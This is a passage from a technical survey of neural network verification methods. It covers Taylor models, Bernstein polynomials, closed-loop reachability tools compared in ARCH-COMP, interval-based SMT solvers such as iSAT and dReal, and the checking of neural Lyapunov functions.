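The dependency problem made the interval search slow, so de Weerdt and his co-authors tried Taylor models.

### A Taylor model of one neuron

A Taylor model of a function f on a box is a polynomial p together with an interval I, such that f(x) − p(x) lies in I for every x in the box. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) describes it as a Taylor series approximation with bounds on the remainder. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, traces the idea to Lanford around 1980 and cites as a highlight its use in 2001 to compute guaranteed bounds on the motion of asteroids.

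For a single neuron tanh(z), with z at most r away from a centre m, Taylor's theorem gives

tanh(z) = tanh(m) + (1 − tanh²(m))(z − m) + ½f″(ξ)(z − m)²,

where ξ is some point between m and z, and f″(ξ) = −2 tanh(ξ)(1 − tanh²(ξ)) is the second derivative. The first two terms form the polynomial. The last term is the remainder, and since ξ is unknown, the solver has to bound f″ over the whole interval. For tanh, f″ always lies between −0.77 and 0.77, so the remainder lies within ±0.385r². With m = 0, the Taylor model is simply z ± 0.385r².

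With r = 0.5, interval arithmetic encloses the neuron's graph in a flat band 0.92 thick, from −0.46 to 0.46, while the Taylor model encloses it in a sloping band only 0.19 thick. With r = 0.25, the thicknesses are 0.49 and 0.048. Halving the interval roughly halves the thickness of the flat band but quarters that of the sloping one. In general, the remainder of an order-k model shrinks in proportion to r^(k + 1).

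The same power of r makes the remainder large on a wide box. With r = 4, the remainder is ±6.2 and the polynomial reaches ±4, so the model's upper bound is 10.2, although the function never exceeds 1. A higher order makes this worse. The second-order model at m = 0 has a remainder of ±r³/3, which is 0.0003 at r = 0.1 but 21 at r = 4.

De Weerdt and his co-authors bounded the derivatives with interval arithmetic, which reintroduces the dependency problem. The formula for f″ contains tanh(ξ) twice, so on a wide interval the computed bounds approach [−2, 2], while the true range is only [−0.77, 0.77]. They found the overestimation more severe for radial basis neurons, because the input appears more often in their derivatives as the order rises. The derivatives of tanh depend on the input only through tanh itself, which stays between −1 and 1.

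They computed both the Taylor model and the plain interval bound on every box and kept the tighter limits. In practice, the search relied on intervals early on, when the boxes were large, and on Taylor models towards the end.

### Two lines instead of one polynomial

Their second method, the polynomial set, places one polynomial below the neuron's graph and another above it, and has no remainder. For a tanh neuron both polynomials are straight lines. The lower line starts at the left end of the graph and the upper line ends at the right end, each as steep as possible without crossing the curve. Neither line leaves the range of values that the neuron takes on the interval, so the bounds are never worse than those of interval arithmetic.

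Multiplying these lines by the output weights and adding the results gives one linear function below the network's output and one above it. For a network with one hidden layer, this amounts to linear bound propagation with the slopes fixed by a rule, and it predates CROWN by years.

The network y = tanh(x) − ½tanh(2x), with x in [−r, r], shows how the three methods compare. Near x = 0 both terms behave like x and almost cancel. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, so it can't use this cancellation. In the Taylor model the two polynomials cancel exactly, leaving only the remainders, which total ±1.155r². By symmetry, every method gives bounds ±B, and the table lists B.

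| r | Interval arithmetic | First-order Taylor model | Two lines per neuron | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.464 | 4.619 | 1.458 | 0.464 |
| 1 | 1.244 | 1.155 | 1.102 | 0.280 |
| 0.5 | 0.843 | 0.289 | 0.423 | 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.014 |

The Taylor model's bounds are three times as loose as those from interval arithmetic on the widest box, but more than six times as tight on the narrowest. The two lines never give the loosest bounds.

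To compare the methods, de Weerdt and colleagues generated 250 random networks for each size of hidden layer, with one, two or three inputs. They ran each search in MATLAB, with and without contractions, using Rump's interval toolbox INTLAB on a 2.4 GHz quad-core processor. They used first-order polynomials for tanh networks and second-order polynomials for radial basis networks. They reported only relative run times, because absolute times depend on the processor, and gave no box counts.

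On tanh networks with two or three inputs, the polynomial set with contractions was fastest. With many neurons, Taylor models came next and plain intervals last. The ranking was similar for radial basis networks. On tanh networks with one input and few neurons, plain intervals were fastest, because a polynomial bound takes longer to compute and had little dependency to remove. Contractions slowed the interval search because its derivative bounds were too loose to trim much.

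Run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons but rose considerably with each extra input. The advantage of the polynomial set also grew with the number of inputs. These results cover only random networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs, so they give little evidence of how the methods would perform on deep or trained networks.

### The number of terms, and Bernstein polynomials

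More inputs also make the polynomials longer. A polynomial of order k in n variables can have up to (n + k)!/(n! k!) terms. That is 10 terms for three inputs at order 2, 6,188 for 12 inputs at order 5, and about 81 million for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image at order 3. In a deep network, each curved activation also raises the polynomial's order, so a solver has to cut off the high-order terms and add bounds on them to the remainder.

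Graphics processors work best on arrays of fixed size, but these polynomials grow. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) therefore restricts its Taylor models to linear or nearly quadratic polynomials. This keeps computation fast but loses most of the benefit of a high order.

Bernstein polynomials are another way to get higher-order bounds. Any polynomial on an interval is a weighted sum of Bernstein basis polynomials, and the weights are called its Bernstein coefficients. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses the fact that the polynomial's values on the interval lie between its smallest and largest coefficients. For x − x² on [0, 1], the coefficients are 0, 0.5 and 0, so the range lies within [0, 0.5], compared with [−1, 1] from interval arithmetic. After one split, the coefficients on [0, 0.5] are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which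 give the exact range, [0, 0.25].

A ReLU is not a polynomial, so a solver first has to bound it above and below with polynomials. *BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, does this. Its output bounds were tighter than those of α-CROWN on four of six networks trained as controllers, and looser on the other two. Memory is the main obstacle, because a full table of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On a graphics processor limited to 10 gigabytes, an earlier version that stored the full table ran out of memory at six inputs. The new version stores the factors of each term instead, and reached 25 inputs. Albool and Shoukry avoid the approximation step by working with networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials.

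### Networks that control a physical system

Researchers now use Taylor models mainly to analyse networks that control a physical system, such as a car or an aircraft. The network reads the system's state at regular intervals and sets the controls, and the laws of motion determine the next state. A verifier starts from a box of possible initial states and computes, for each later time, a set that contains every state the system can reach. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period they cover.

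Each set is the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose the motion turns a square of states by 45 degrees at every step and the verifier encloses the result in an upright square. Each new square is about 1.41 times as wide as the previous one, so after ten steps the square is 32 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has not grown. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

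Iraky and Sogokon (2026), in *TERA*, explain that Taylor models reduce overestimation by preserving the dependencies between variables. Each state variable remains a polynomial in the initial state, so a rotated set stays rotated. However, the remainders are still intervals. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, passing them through several Taylor models in a row can produce a large error.

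An annual friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, tests verifiers on such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, some in several versions. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the physical system. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bound propagation and JuliaReach uses zonotopes, which are sets with parallel opposite faces that can tilt with the motion. CORA uses a curved generalisation of zonotopes for both the system and the network, and immrax combines interval methods and tilted polytopes with linear bounds on the network.

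| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The tools attempted different instances, so their totals do not rank them. One of CORA's 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only a smaller set of initial states. immrax modelled the network as acting continuously instead of at intervals, which changes the problem. It refuted the property of a single pendulum that the other three tools proved. The report also lists immrax's result for the attitude of a rotating body as refuted in one place and proved in another.

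Splitting the initial box is still important, as it was in 2009. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds to prove the property, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for initial ranges a hundredth as wide. For one double pendulum, JuliaReach needed 72 boxes and 825 seconds, CROWN-Reach needed 225 boxes and 67 seconds, and CORA did not reach an answer.

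How a network was trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool does. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation with a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained to withstand small changes in its input.

None of these controllers has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and system causes much of the remaining difficulty. The controller for the pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof about ten seconds of operation must cover 500 control steps. No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition. The tools settled essentially the same instances as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries.

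### Bringing the physics into linear bound propagation

CROWN-Reach bounds the network and the physical system by different methods and then has to combine the results. *Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, introduces a verifier called CLIPPER that uses linear bounds for both.

For each nonlinear term in the equations of motion, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, CLIPPER stores lower and upper values on a grid. Interpolating linearly between the lower values gives a surface below the term, and the upper values give a surface above it. To get a single linear lower bound, CLIPPER picks a slope and shifts a plane with that slope down until it is no higher than any stored lower value. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

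When every operation has linear bounds, the whole control loop can be treated as one long network, with each time step adding layers. CLIPPER normally computes a box for each step in turn. If these boxes are too loose for a proof, it substitutes backwards through the earlier steps to the initial state, which keeps the relations between variables that the boxes lose. It can split the initial box, the range of a state variable at a later step, or the input range of a neuron.

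CLIPPER's developers tested it on 12 instances from the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks and counted 10 as solved, against eight for CORA and seven for immrax. In four of the 12, the property appears to be false, and a tool only had to compute the reachable sets for the instance to count as solved. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties, and CORA proved five. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast as two older tools that encode the loop as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

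These figures do not apply to the competition, because CLIPPER handles only discrete time. The tests replaced the continuous motion with straight-line steps, which can change whether a property is true. For example, all four competition tools proved that a cart stabilised by a rotating weight reaches its target with each of two controllers, but the discrete version appears to miss it. CORA failed on the discrete quadrotor and attitude benchmarks, although it verified both in the 2026 competition.

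CLIPPER's main weakness is that it reports each reachable set as an upright box, which causes the wrapping effect when the motion rotates the set. CORA's final sets were the tightest on six instances and CLIPPER's on two. On a vehicle that turns as it drives, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13.

Splitting later states as well as the initial box made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times as tight for the same number of pieces. CLIPPER never split a neuron, because most of the error came from the equations of motion. In the turning vehicle's controller, only seven of 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass.

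A larger test used an emergency braking system whose controller works from camera images. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER's developers settled 1,116 of these. A simple calculation of the stopping distance, which needs no analysis of the network, was enough for 1,105 of those 1,116.

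## Sigmoid networks given to interval-based SMT solvers

The searches described so far bound a network's output and compare the bound with a target. A solver can also work backwards, starting from an output that would violate the property and removing the inputs that cannot produce it. Interval constraint propagation combines the forward and backward steps.

Researchers have used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers for this. An SMT solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. To prove that a network never gives a dangerous output, an engineer writes the network as equations and adds two constraints: the input is in the allowed box, and the output is dangerous. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds. Any solution is a counterexample.

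### Forwards and backwards through a neuron

For a sigmoid neuron with weighted sum z and output y = σ(z), the solver keeps an interval for every variable and shrinks these intervals in two ways:

- The forward step uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of z from the inputs, and then the range of y from that of z.
- The backward step uses the sigmoid's inverse, z = ln(y/(1 − y)), to turn an interval for y into one for z. It then solves the weighted sum for each input in turn, using the intervals of z and of the other inputs.

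For example, a network might have two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a = σ(x₁ + x₂) and b = σ(−x₁ − x₂). The two outputs always add up to 1, so they cannot both be at least 0.6. The solver treats each neuron separately, so it has to derive this.

The forward step puts both outputs between 0.12 and 0.88, which doesn't settle the question. The backward step narrows the input ranges. An output of at least 0.6 requires z ≥ ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the condition on a becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.405. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0.405 − 1 = −0.595, and the same holds for x₂. The condition on b becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.405, which lowers the upper bounds in the same way.

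| Condition applied | Interval left for x₁ and for x₂ |
|---|---|
| none yet | [−1, 1] |
| a ≥ 0.6 | [−0.595, 1] |
| b ≥ 0.6 | [−0.595, 0.189] |
| a ≥ 0.6 again | empty, because x₁ would have to be at least 0.216 |

Three steps prove, without splitting, that no solution exists. But if both outputs must be at least 0.51, the same proof takes 26 steps, and at 0.501 it takes 251, because each step moves a bound by only about 0.008.

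A practical solver therefore ignores improvements below a set size and splits an interval instead. At 0.501, cutting the range of x₁ into 256 equal pieces is enough, because on each piece the two conditions immediately contradict each other over x₂. The range of x₂ never needs splitting. A linear program needs no splitting because it combines the two conditions, and adding them gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.008.

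### HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3

An ordinary SMT solver has one part that chooses which constraints should be true and another that checks whether they are compatible. *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) describes iSAT, an algorithm that merges the two. It chooses one half of an interval in the same way that it chooses true or false for a logical variable. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, iSAT records the reason as a new constraint, which can also rule out other parts of the search. HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3 are successive implementations of this algorithm.

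All three solvers accept functions such as exp and cos, and they round interval endpoints outwards. Before solving, they break each formula into single operations connected by auxiliary variables.

The algorithm does not split intervals below a minimum width. If a box that small still satisfies every constraint separately, the solver returns it as a candidate solution, although it may contain no point that satisfies them all at once. A proof that no solution exists is reliable, but a candidate solution still needs checking. dReal, another interval-based solver, also gives approximate answers, and the more recent JET uses the same kind of propagation.

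### Why wide sums are difficult

The backward step computes each input's interval as if all the other inputs could take their most favourable values. This weakens the narrowing only slightly when there are two inputs, but with many inputs the step may not narrow the intervals at all.

Suppose a neuron averages n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the average must be at least 0.9. Any n − 1 of the inputs could be 1, so the remaining input only has to be at least 1 − 0.1n.

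| Inputs | Interval left for each | Share of the box left | Share that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0.8, 1] | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | [0.5, 1] | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | [0, 1] | 100% | 0.00003% |

With ten inputs, the backward step removes nothing, even though fewer than one point in three million meets the condition. The step can shorten an input's interval only if the gap between the required sum and the largest possible sum is smaller than the range of that input's contribution. This will rarely be true for a neuron with 784 pixel inputs, so the solver usually has to rely on forward interval arithmetic and splitting.

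Deeper layers add the dependency problem to the forward step, because the terms of their sums come from neurons that share inputs.

### Boxes in place of the sigmoid

In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella used HySAT to verify a sigmoid network. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, calls this the first work on automated verification of such networks. The network predicted the position of the end of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. It had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. The aim was to prove that the predicted position always stayed within a safe range.

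Their tool, NeVer, gave HySAT an approximation of the sigmoid. It divided the z-axis into pieces of equal width and, on each piece, let y take any value between the sigmoid's values at the two ends. On the piece from 0 to 0.5, for example, y could be anything from 0.5 to 0.622. The resulting boxes contain the whole curve, so if the approximate network is safe, the real one is too. The approximation also reduces the problem to linear constraints and logical cases, which many more solvers can handle.

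The approximate network can give outputs that the real one cannot, so when HySAT found a counterexample, NeVer ran the real network on it. If the real output was unsafe, the property was false. Otherwise the counterexample was spurious, and NeVer made the boxes narrower and tried again. Halving the boxes' width roughly halves their height but doubles the number of cases for each neuron. NeVer did not use the counterexample to decide where narrower boxes would help.

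Pulina and Tacchella also added spurious counterexamples, with their correct outputs, to the training data. The retrained networks kept their outputs closer to the safe range. A blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), points out that repeated retraining is hard to imagine for networks that take long to train. It also objects that a proof is hardly necessary, since an extra line of code could clamp any output to the safe range. The clamping objection does not apply to the local properties that Pulina and Tacchella studied later, such as whether similar inputs give similar outputs.

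Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then compared the leading SMT solvers on network problems, which they called "an outstanding challenge" for such solvers. Leofante and colleagues put the limit of this early work at tens of neurons. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an SMT solver for ReLU networks, puts it at 20 hidden neurons.

### iSAT3 and a pole on a cart

Scheibler and colleagues gave iSAT3 the exact sigmoid. Their network balanced a pole on a moving cart. It read the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and set the force on the cart every 0.02 seconds. They wanted to know which states the system could reach within a given number of control steps.

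The formula needed a copy of the network and of the laws of motion for every step. iSAT3 cannot handle differential equations, so each copy approximated the motion with ten smaller steps of numerical integration. This produced more than 400 constraints. The solver had 900 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

| Control steps | Single operations | Built-in functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 s | 0.34 s |
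| 2 | 95.1 s | 0.36 s |
| 3 | 660 s | 0.40 s |
| 4 | over 900 s | 0.43 s |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.70 s |
| 500 | out of memory | 75.3 s |

The column of single operations shows results for the ordinary translation. Scheibler and colleagues traced its poor performance to its many auxiliary variables. The solver discarded many improvements to their intervals as too small, which left the later intervals wider. The solver also often updated a variable before the variables it depended on, and then had to update it again.

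For the other column, they extended iSAT3 with functions that calculate the network's action and the system's next state in one operation each. The solver then had to handle only the four state variables and the force at each control step. For three steps, the solver's variable count fell from 187,804 to 361.

The times in the table are for a simple property that mainly requires forward steps. Another property required many deductions from outputs back to inputs. With the ordinary translation, the solver could handle two control steps of this property but not three. With the built-in functions, it solved ten steps, the longest case reported for this property, in 1.74 seconds. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that only very basic safety properties could be verified, partly because nested exponentials make it hard to deduce a network's inputs from its outputs. Intervals also widened over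 long calculations, and the 500-step problem needed numbers with 1,024 bits of precision.

Ehlers cites these experiments as evidence that verification is already challenging for a network with 26 nodes. That number is a poor guide to how large a network alone iSAT3 could bound, because the solver had to handle both the network and the physics for every control step.

### Three ways to encode a sigmoid

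Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, tested networks without any physics attached. They compared three ways of giving iSAT a sigmoid:

- A dedicated propagator applies the sigmoid and its inverse directly, in one operation.
- A composed formula uses operations that iSAT already has. iSAT has no division, so the formula is y · (1 + exp(−z)) = 1.
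- An approximation uses boxes like those of Pulina and Tacchella, with a fixed width of 0.5 for z between −8 and 8.

The composed formula uses each variable only once, so in exact arithmetic it gives the same intervals as the dedicated propagator. But it needs several operations per neuron, and it adds auxiliary variables that the solver can also split.

The main test used 16 networks that advise whether a train should make an emergency stop. Each takes as input the train's speed, its position and the position of the train ahead. The networks had two to five hidden layers and 24 to 500 hidden neurons. Grundt and colleagues checked each network in four situations, with a limit of four hours per run. The averages in the last column are calculated from their totals, after subtracting four hours for every run that timed out.

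| Encoding | Runs finished, of 64 | Total time | Average per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated propagator | 36 | 4.87 days | 8 minutes |
| Composed formula | 32 | 5.74 days | 18 minutes |
| Boxes | 26 | 7.14 days | 45 minutes |

Some finished runs produced only a candidate solution. In one of the four situations, the dedicated propagator and the composed formula each proved the property for two networks, while the boxes proved it for none.

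Grundt and colleagues suspect that the boxes were slow because they add so many logical cases. Each neuron has 34 cases, counting the two open-ended boxes, so 20 neurons allow about 4 × 10³⁰ combinations. The solver can rule out most of these without listing them, but it still has to search the rest. The researchers dropped this encoding from the later tests.

They also found that iSAT was slow to read long sums. It stored a sum as a chain of nested additions. They changed it to add the terms in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on, which reduced both preparation and solving time. Even so, the solving time for their test formula, an average of n variables, grew exponentially with n. The solver ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory when the sum had more than 4,096 terms.

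With this improvement, they tried to prove that the train networks always advise braking when a train moving at 20 to 80 metres per second is already within the safety distance of 400 metres. Using the dedicated propagator, iSAT finished on eight of the 16 networks and proved six safe, whereas with the composed formula it finished on four and proved two safe. The largest networks proved safe had 200 hidden neurons, but iSAT failed on some much smaller ones, including one with 50, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to what it can verify.

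The dedicated propagator had almost no advantage on two classifiers of handwritten digits, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. Grundt and colleagues took 20 images and let each pixel change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They checked each of the nine wrong labels separately, for a total of 360 runs per method across the two networks. The dedicated propagator completed 119 proofs and the composed formula 118, and all other runs timed out. An image is proved safe only if all nine of its runs succeed, so the share of images proved safe may be lower than the one third of runs that succeeded.

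These classifiers are far larger than the networks of 2010 to 2015, but their input boxes are tiny. A small box keeps each neuron's range narrow, so forward interval arithmetic may be accurate enough for a proof. This would also explain why the two encodings did equally well.

Grundt and colleagues recommend writing a dedicated propagator only for activation functions that occur often. They see iSAT's strength as its ability to quickly support a new activation function through a composed formula, rather than its handling of the weighted sums. They did not compare iSAT with any network verifier.

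### General SMT solvers since 2023

A 2023 evaluation tested four widely used SMT solvers on networks that predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine sensor readings. None of them is built around interval propagation the way iSAT is. The networks had either one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two hidden layers with 16 and 8 neurons or 32 and 16. Each solver had an hour to decide whether a small change in the input could change an output by more than a given tolerance. There were 30 such problems for each activation function.

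| Activation | MathSAT | cvc5 | Z3 | Yices2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 29 | 29 | 26 | 26 |
| Sigmoid | 7 | 0 | not supported | not supported |
| tanh | 0 | 0 | not supported | not supported |

All seven sigmoid results were proofs for the looser of two tolerances. This tolerance allowed an output to change by 1, while the data had a range of only 1 or 2. With one layer of 32 neurons and the smallest input box, MathSAT took 0.045 seconds for the ReLU network and 1,475 seconds for the sigmoid network. Larger input boxes were generally harder for every solver. On the ReLU network with 64 neurons, MathSAT's proof time rose from 0.07 seconds on the smallest box to 2,891 seconds on the largest, which was a hundred times as wide in each direction.

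Researchers do not seem to have published tests of iSAT or these four solvers on networks from 2025 or 2026. Pulina and Tacchella moved to other methods. *pyNeVer* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella) adopted techniques from the network verifiers ERAN and NNV, and *NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) compared the tool's successor with α,β-CROWN. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) described branch and bound as the technique that the field considers most efficient. Leofante and colleagues argued in 2018 that general-purpose reasoning tools were unlikely to verify modern networks, and that developers should consider running verifiers on the same hardware that trains the networks. α,β-CROWN now does this with graphics processors.

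## dReal and the checking of neural Lyapunov functions

dReal, an SMT solver that Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke published in 2013, uses interval constraint propagation, as iSAT does. iSAT doesn't indicate how close a candidate solution is to an actual one, whereas an inconclusive answer from dReal has a precise meaning. For years, dReal was the usual tool for checking neural Lyapunov functions, which are networks trained to show that a system settles to a state of rest.

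### What "δ-satisfiable" means

The user of dReal chooses a small positive number δ. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define the two possible answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that no point satisfies the formula, and it amounts to a proof.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that some point satisfies a loosened formula, in which every constraint may miss by up to δ.

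Loosening turns x = 0 into |x| ≤ δ. For inequalities, *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) turns t > 0 into t > −δ. If the original formula has no solution but the loosened one does, dReal may return either "unsat" or "δ-sat", and both are correct.

A true property can therefore go unproved. The function x − x² on [0, 1] has a maximum of 0.25, so it always stays below 0.26. To prove this, the user asks dReal for a counterexample, which is an x with

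x − x² ≥ 0.26.

No x satisfies x − x² ≥ 0.26. But with δ = 0.02 the loosened constraint is x − x² ≥ 0.24, which x = 0.5 satisfies, so dReal may return "δ-satisfiable". With any δ below 0.01 the loosened constraint has no solution either, so dReal has to return "unsatisfiable".

For some true properties, no positive δ guarantees that dReal will find a proof. A counterexample to "x − x² never exceeds 0.25" would need x − x² > 0.25, and x = 0.5 satisfies the loosened version of this inequality for every positive δ. Plain branch and bound never ends on this problem. dReal does stop, but it may not produce a proof.

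A smaller δ can require much more computation. In the algorithm that Gao and colleagues analyse, the solver splits boxes until every side is shorter than a width at which no constraint can vary by more than δ within a box. For a typical smooth function, that width is proportional to δ. Making δ ten times smaller can produce up to 100 times as many boxes with two variables, and up to a million times as many with six. The solver discards most regions long before they reach the minimum width, so the extra boxes are concentrated around points where the property is nearly false.

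In exchange, the algorithm always finishes. No algorithm can exactly decide every formula that contains the sine function. Gao and colleagues proved that the loosened question is decidable for a wide class of functions, as long as every variable is bounded. They proved this by laying a grid over the box, fine enough that no constraint changes by more than δ/4 between neighbouring points, and evaluating the constraints at each grid point.

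They also argue that "δ-satisfiable" is a useful warning, because a system "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice" if a shift of δ in its equations would make it unsafe. This is reasonable for a safety limit with some margin, but it doesn't work for a condition that holds with equality at some point by design, as the conditions on a Lyapunov function do.

### Lyapunov functions

An equilibrium is a state in which a system remains, such as a pendulum hanging straight down. A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings, so it eventually comes to rest. A Lyapunov function V generalises this energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path of the system. If V decreases throughout the set where V ≤ c, and that set lies inside the region under study, then every path that starts in the set stays there and approaches the equilibrium. Control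 engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

Checking that V falls does not require solving the equations of motion. If the states x₁ and x₂ change at the rates f₁ and f₂, then V changes at the rate

V̇ = (∂V/∂x₁)f₁ + (∂V/∂x₂)f₂,

and this must be negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. When V is a network, its gradient contains the derivative of every activation function. When a second network controls the system, f₁ and f₂ contain that network too. The condition usually applies only where V lies between two limits, so the verifier has to bound V, its gradient and the dynamics together.

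Separate bounds on these quantities can be far too loose, even without a network. Suppose that a system spirals in towards the origin with f₁ = −x₁ + 5x₂ and f₂ = −5x₁ − x₂, and that V = x₁² + x₂². Then V̇ = 2x₁f₁ + 2x₂f₂ = −2(x₁² + x₂²), because the terms 10x₁x₂ and −10x₁x₂ cancel. On the box where both states lie between 0.9 and 1.1, V̇ never rises above −3.24. Interval arithmetic misses the cancellation:

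- 2x₁ lies in [1.8, 2.2] and f₁ in [3.4, 4.6], so their product is at most 10.12.
- 2x₂ lies in [1.8, 2.2] and f₂ in [−6.6, −5.4], so their product is at most −9.72.

The sum gives V̇ ≤ 0.4, which proves nothing. Cutting the box into quarters is enough for a proof.

Linear bounds succeed without splitting. If g ≤ G and f ≥ F, then (G − g)(f − F) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives gf ≤ Gf + Fg − GF. Applying the rule to both products and adding the results gives

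V̇ ≤ 7.04 − 6.4x₁ − 4.4x₂,

which is at most −2.68 on the box. The remaining gap comes from the products, and a neural Lyapunov function with many states has many of them.

### How dReal came to check learned functions

Lyapunov functions are hard to find by hand, and *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) traces attempts to find them with neural networks back to the 1990s. Training only lowers the error at sampled states, so the result needs a separate proof. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao, one of dReal's developers, combined training and proof. They trained a network with one hidden layer, used dReal to look for counterexamples, meaning states where the learned function did not decrease, added those states to the training data and repeated the process. Others adopted the approach, sometimes with different solvers. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*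 sped up the training by using a gradient search to find counterexamples.

LyZNet is a Python tool that trains a network to solve Zubov's equation and then passes the network to dReal. The equation's solution is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the largest possible region of attraction, so a network that solves it well can certify most of that region. Liu and colleagues verified 94.8 per cent of the region by volume for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, against 94.1 per cent for an established method based on polynomials. They verified 82 per cent for a model of two linked power generators, against 19 per cent for the polynomial method. The networks had two hidden layers of 30 neurons. Verification took between 200 and 2,000 seconds on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor, including the repeated runs needed to find the largest provable region.

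dReal can return false counterexamples near the equilibrium. For example, a one-variable system with f = −x + x³ and V = x² has V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴, which is negative for all nonzero x between −0.5 and 0.5. But V̇ approaches zero as x does, so the loosened constraint V̇ ≥ −δ has solutions near the origin however small δ is. Dividing by 2x² removes the problem, because the condition becomes −1 + x² < 0 and the left side is at most −0.75 on the whole interval. Liu and colleagues use the mean value theorem to do the same with several variables, and near the equilibrium they use a simple quadratic function instead of the network.

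The number of variables was a harder obstacle. For a system with ten states and a quadratic Lyapunov function, dReal ran for over 12 hours on the largest box without returning an answer. Liu and colleagues then split the system into five linked pairs of states and checked each pair separately, which took about two seconds but gave a somewhat more conservative result. This splitting depends on the system having weakly linked parts.

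### α,β-CROWN against dReal

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, replaced dReal with an extended version of α,β-CROWN. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, then had to prove that V̇ < 0 wherever V lies between two limits, c₁ and c₂. They also checked that no path leaves the box under study. The proof excludes the set V ≤ c₁ because a trained V is rarely exactly zero at the equilibrium. It therefore shows that every path enters this small set and stays there, but not that the path reaches the equilibrium. In the two-state and four-state systems, the set made up less than 0.1 per cent of the region of attraction.

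Network verifiers could not previously handle the gradient of V. Li and colleagues added linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid, which are bell-shaped curves. The verifier could already have bounded the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), by bounding the tanh and then the square, but they found the resulting bounds much too loose. They instead bounded the bell curve directly, with one line above it and one below. By 2026 the verifier could add the gradient calculation automatically, as the tutorial by Li and colleagues describes.

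The table gives their times and ratios calculated from them. Each pendulum and path-tracking system appears twice, once with a looser limit on the controller's force or steering and once with a tighter one.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | 9,966 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, looser limit | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | 406 |
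| Pendulum, tighter limit | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | 434 |
| Path tracking, looser limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s | 30 |
| Path tracking, tighter limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s | 39 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | no result | 76,443 s | |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | no time given | 104,614 s | |

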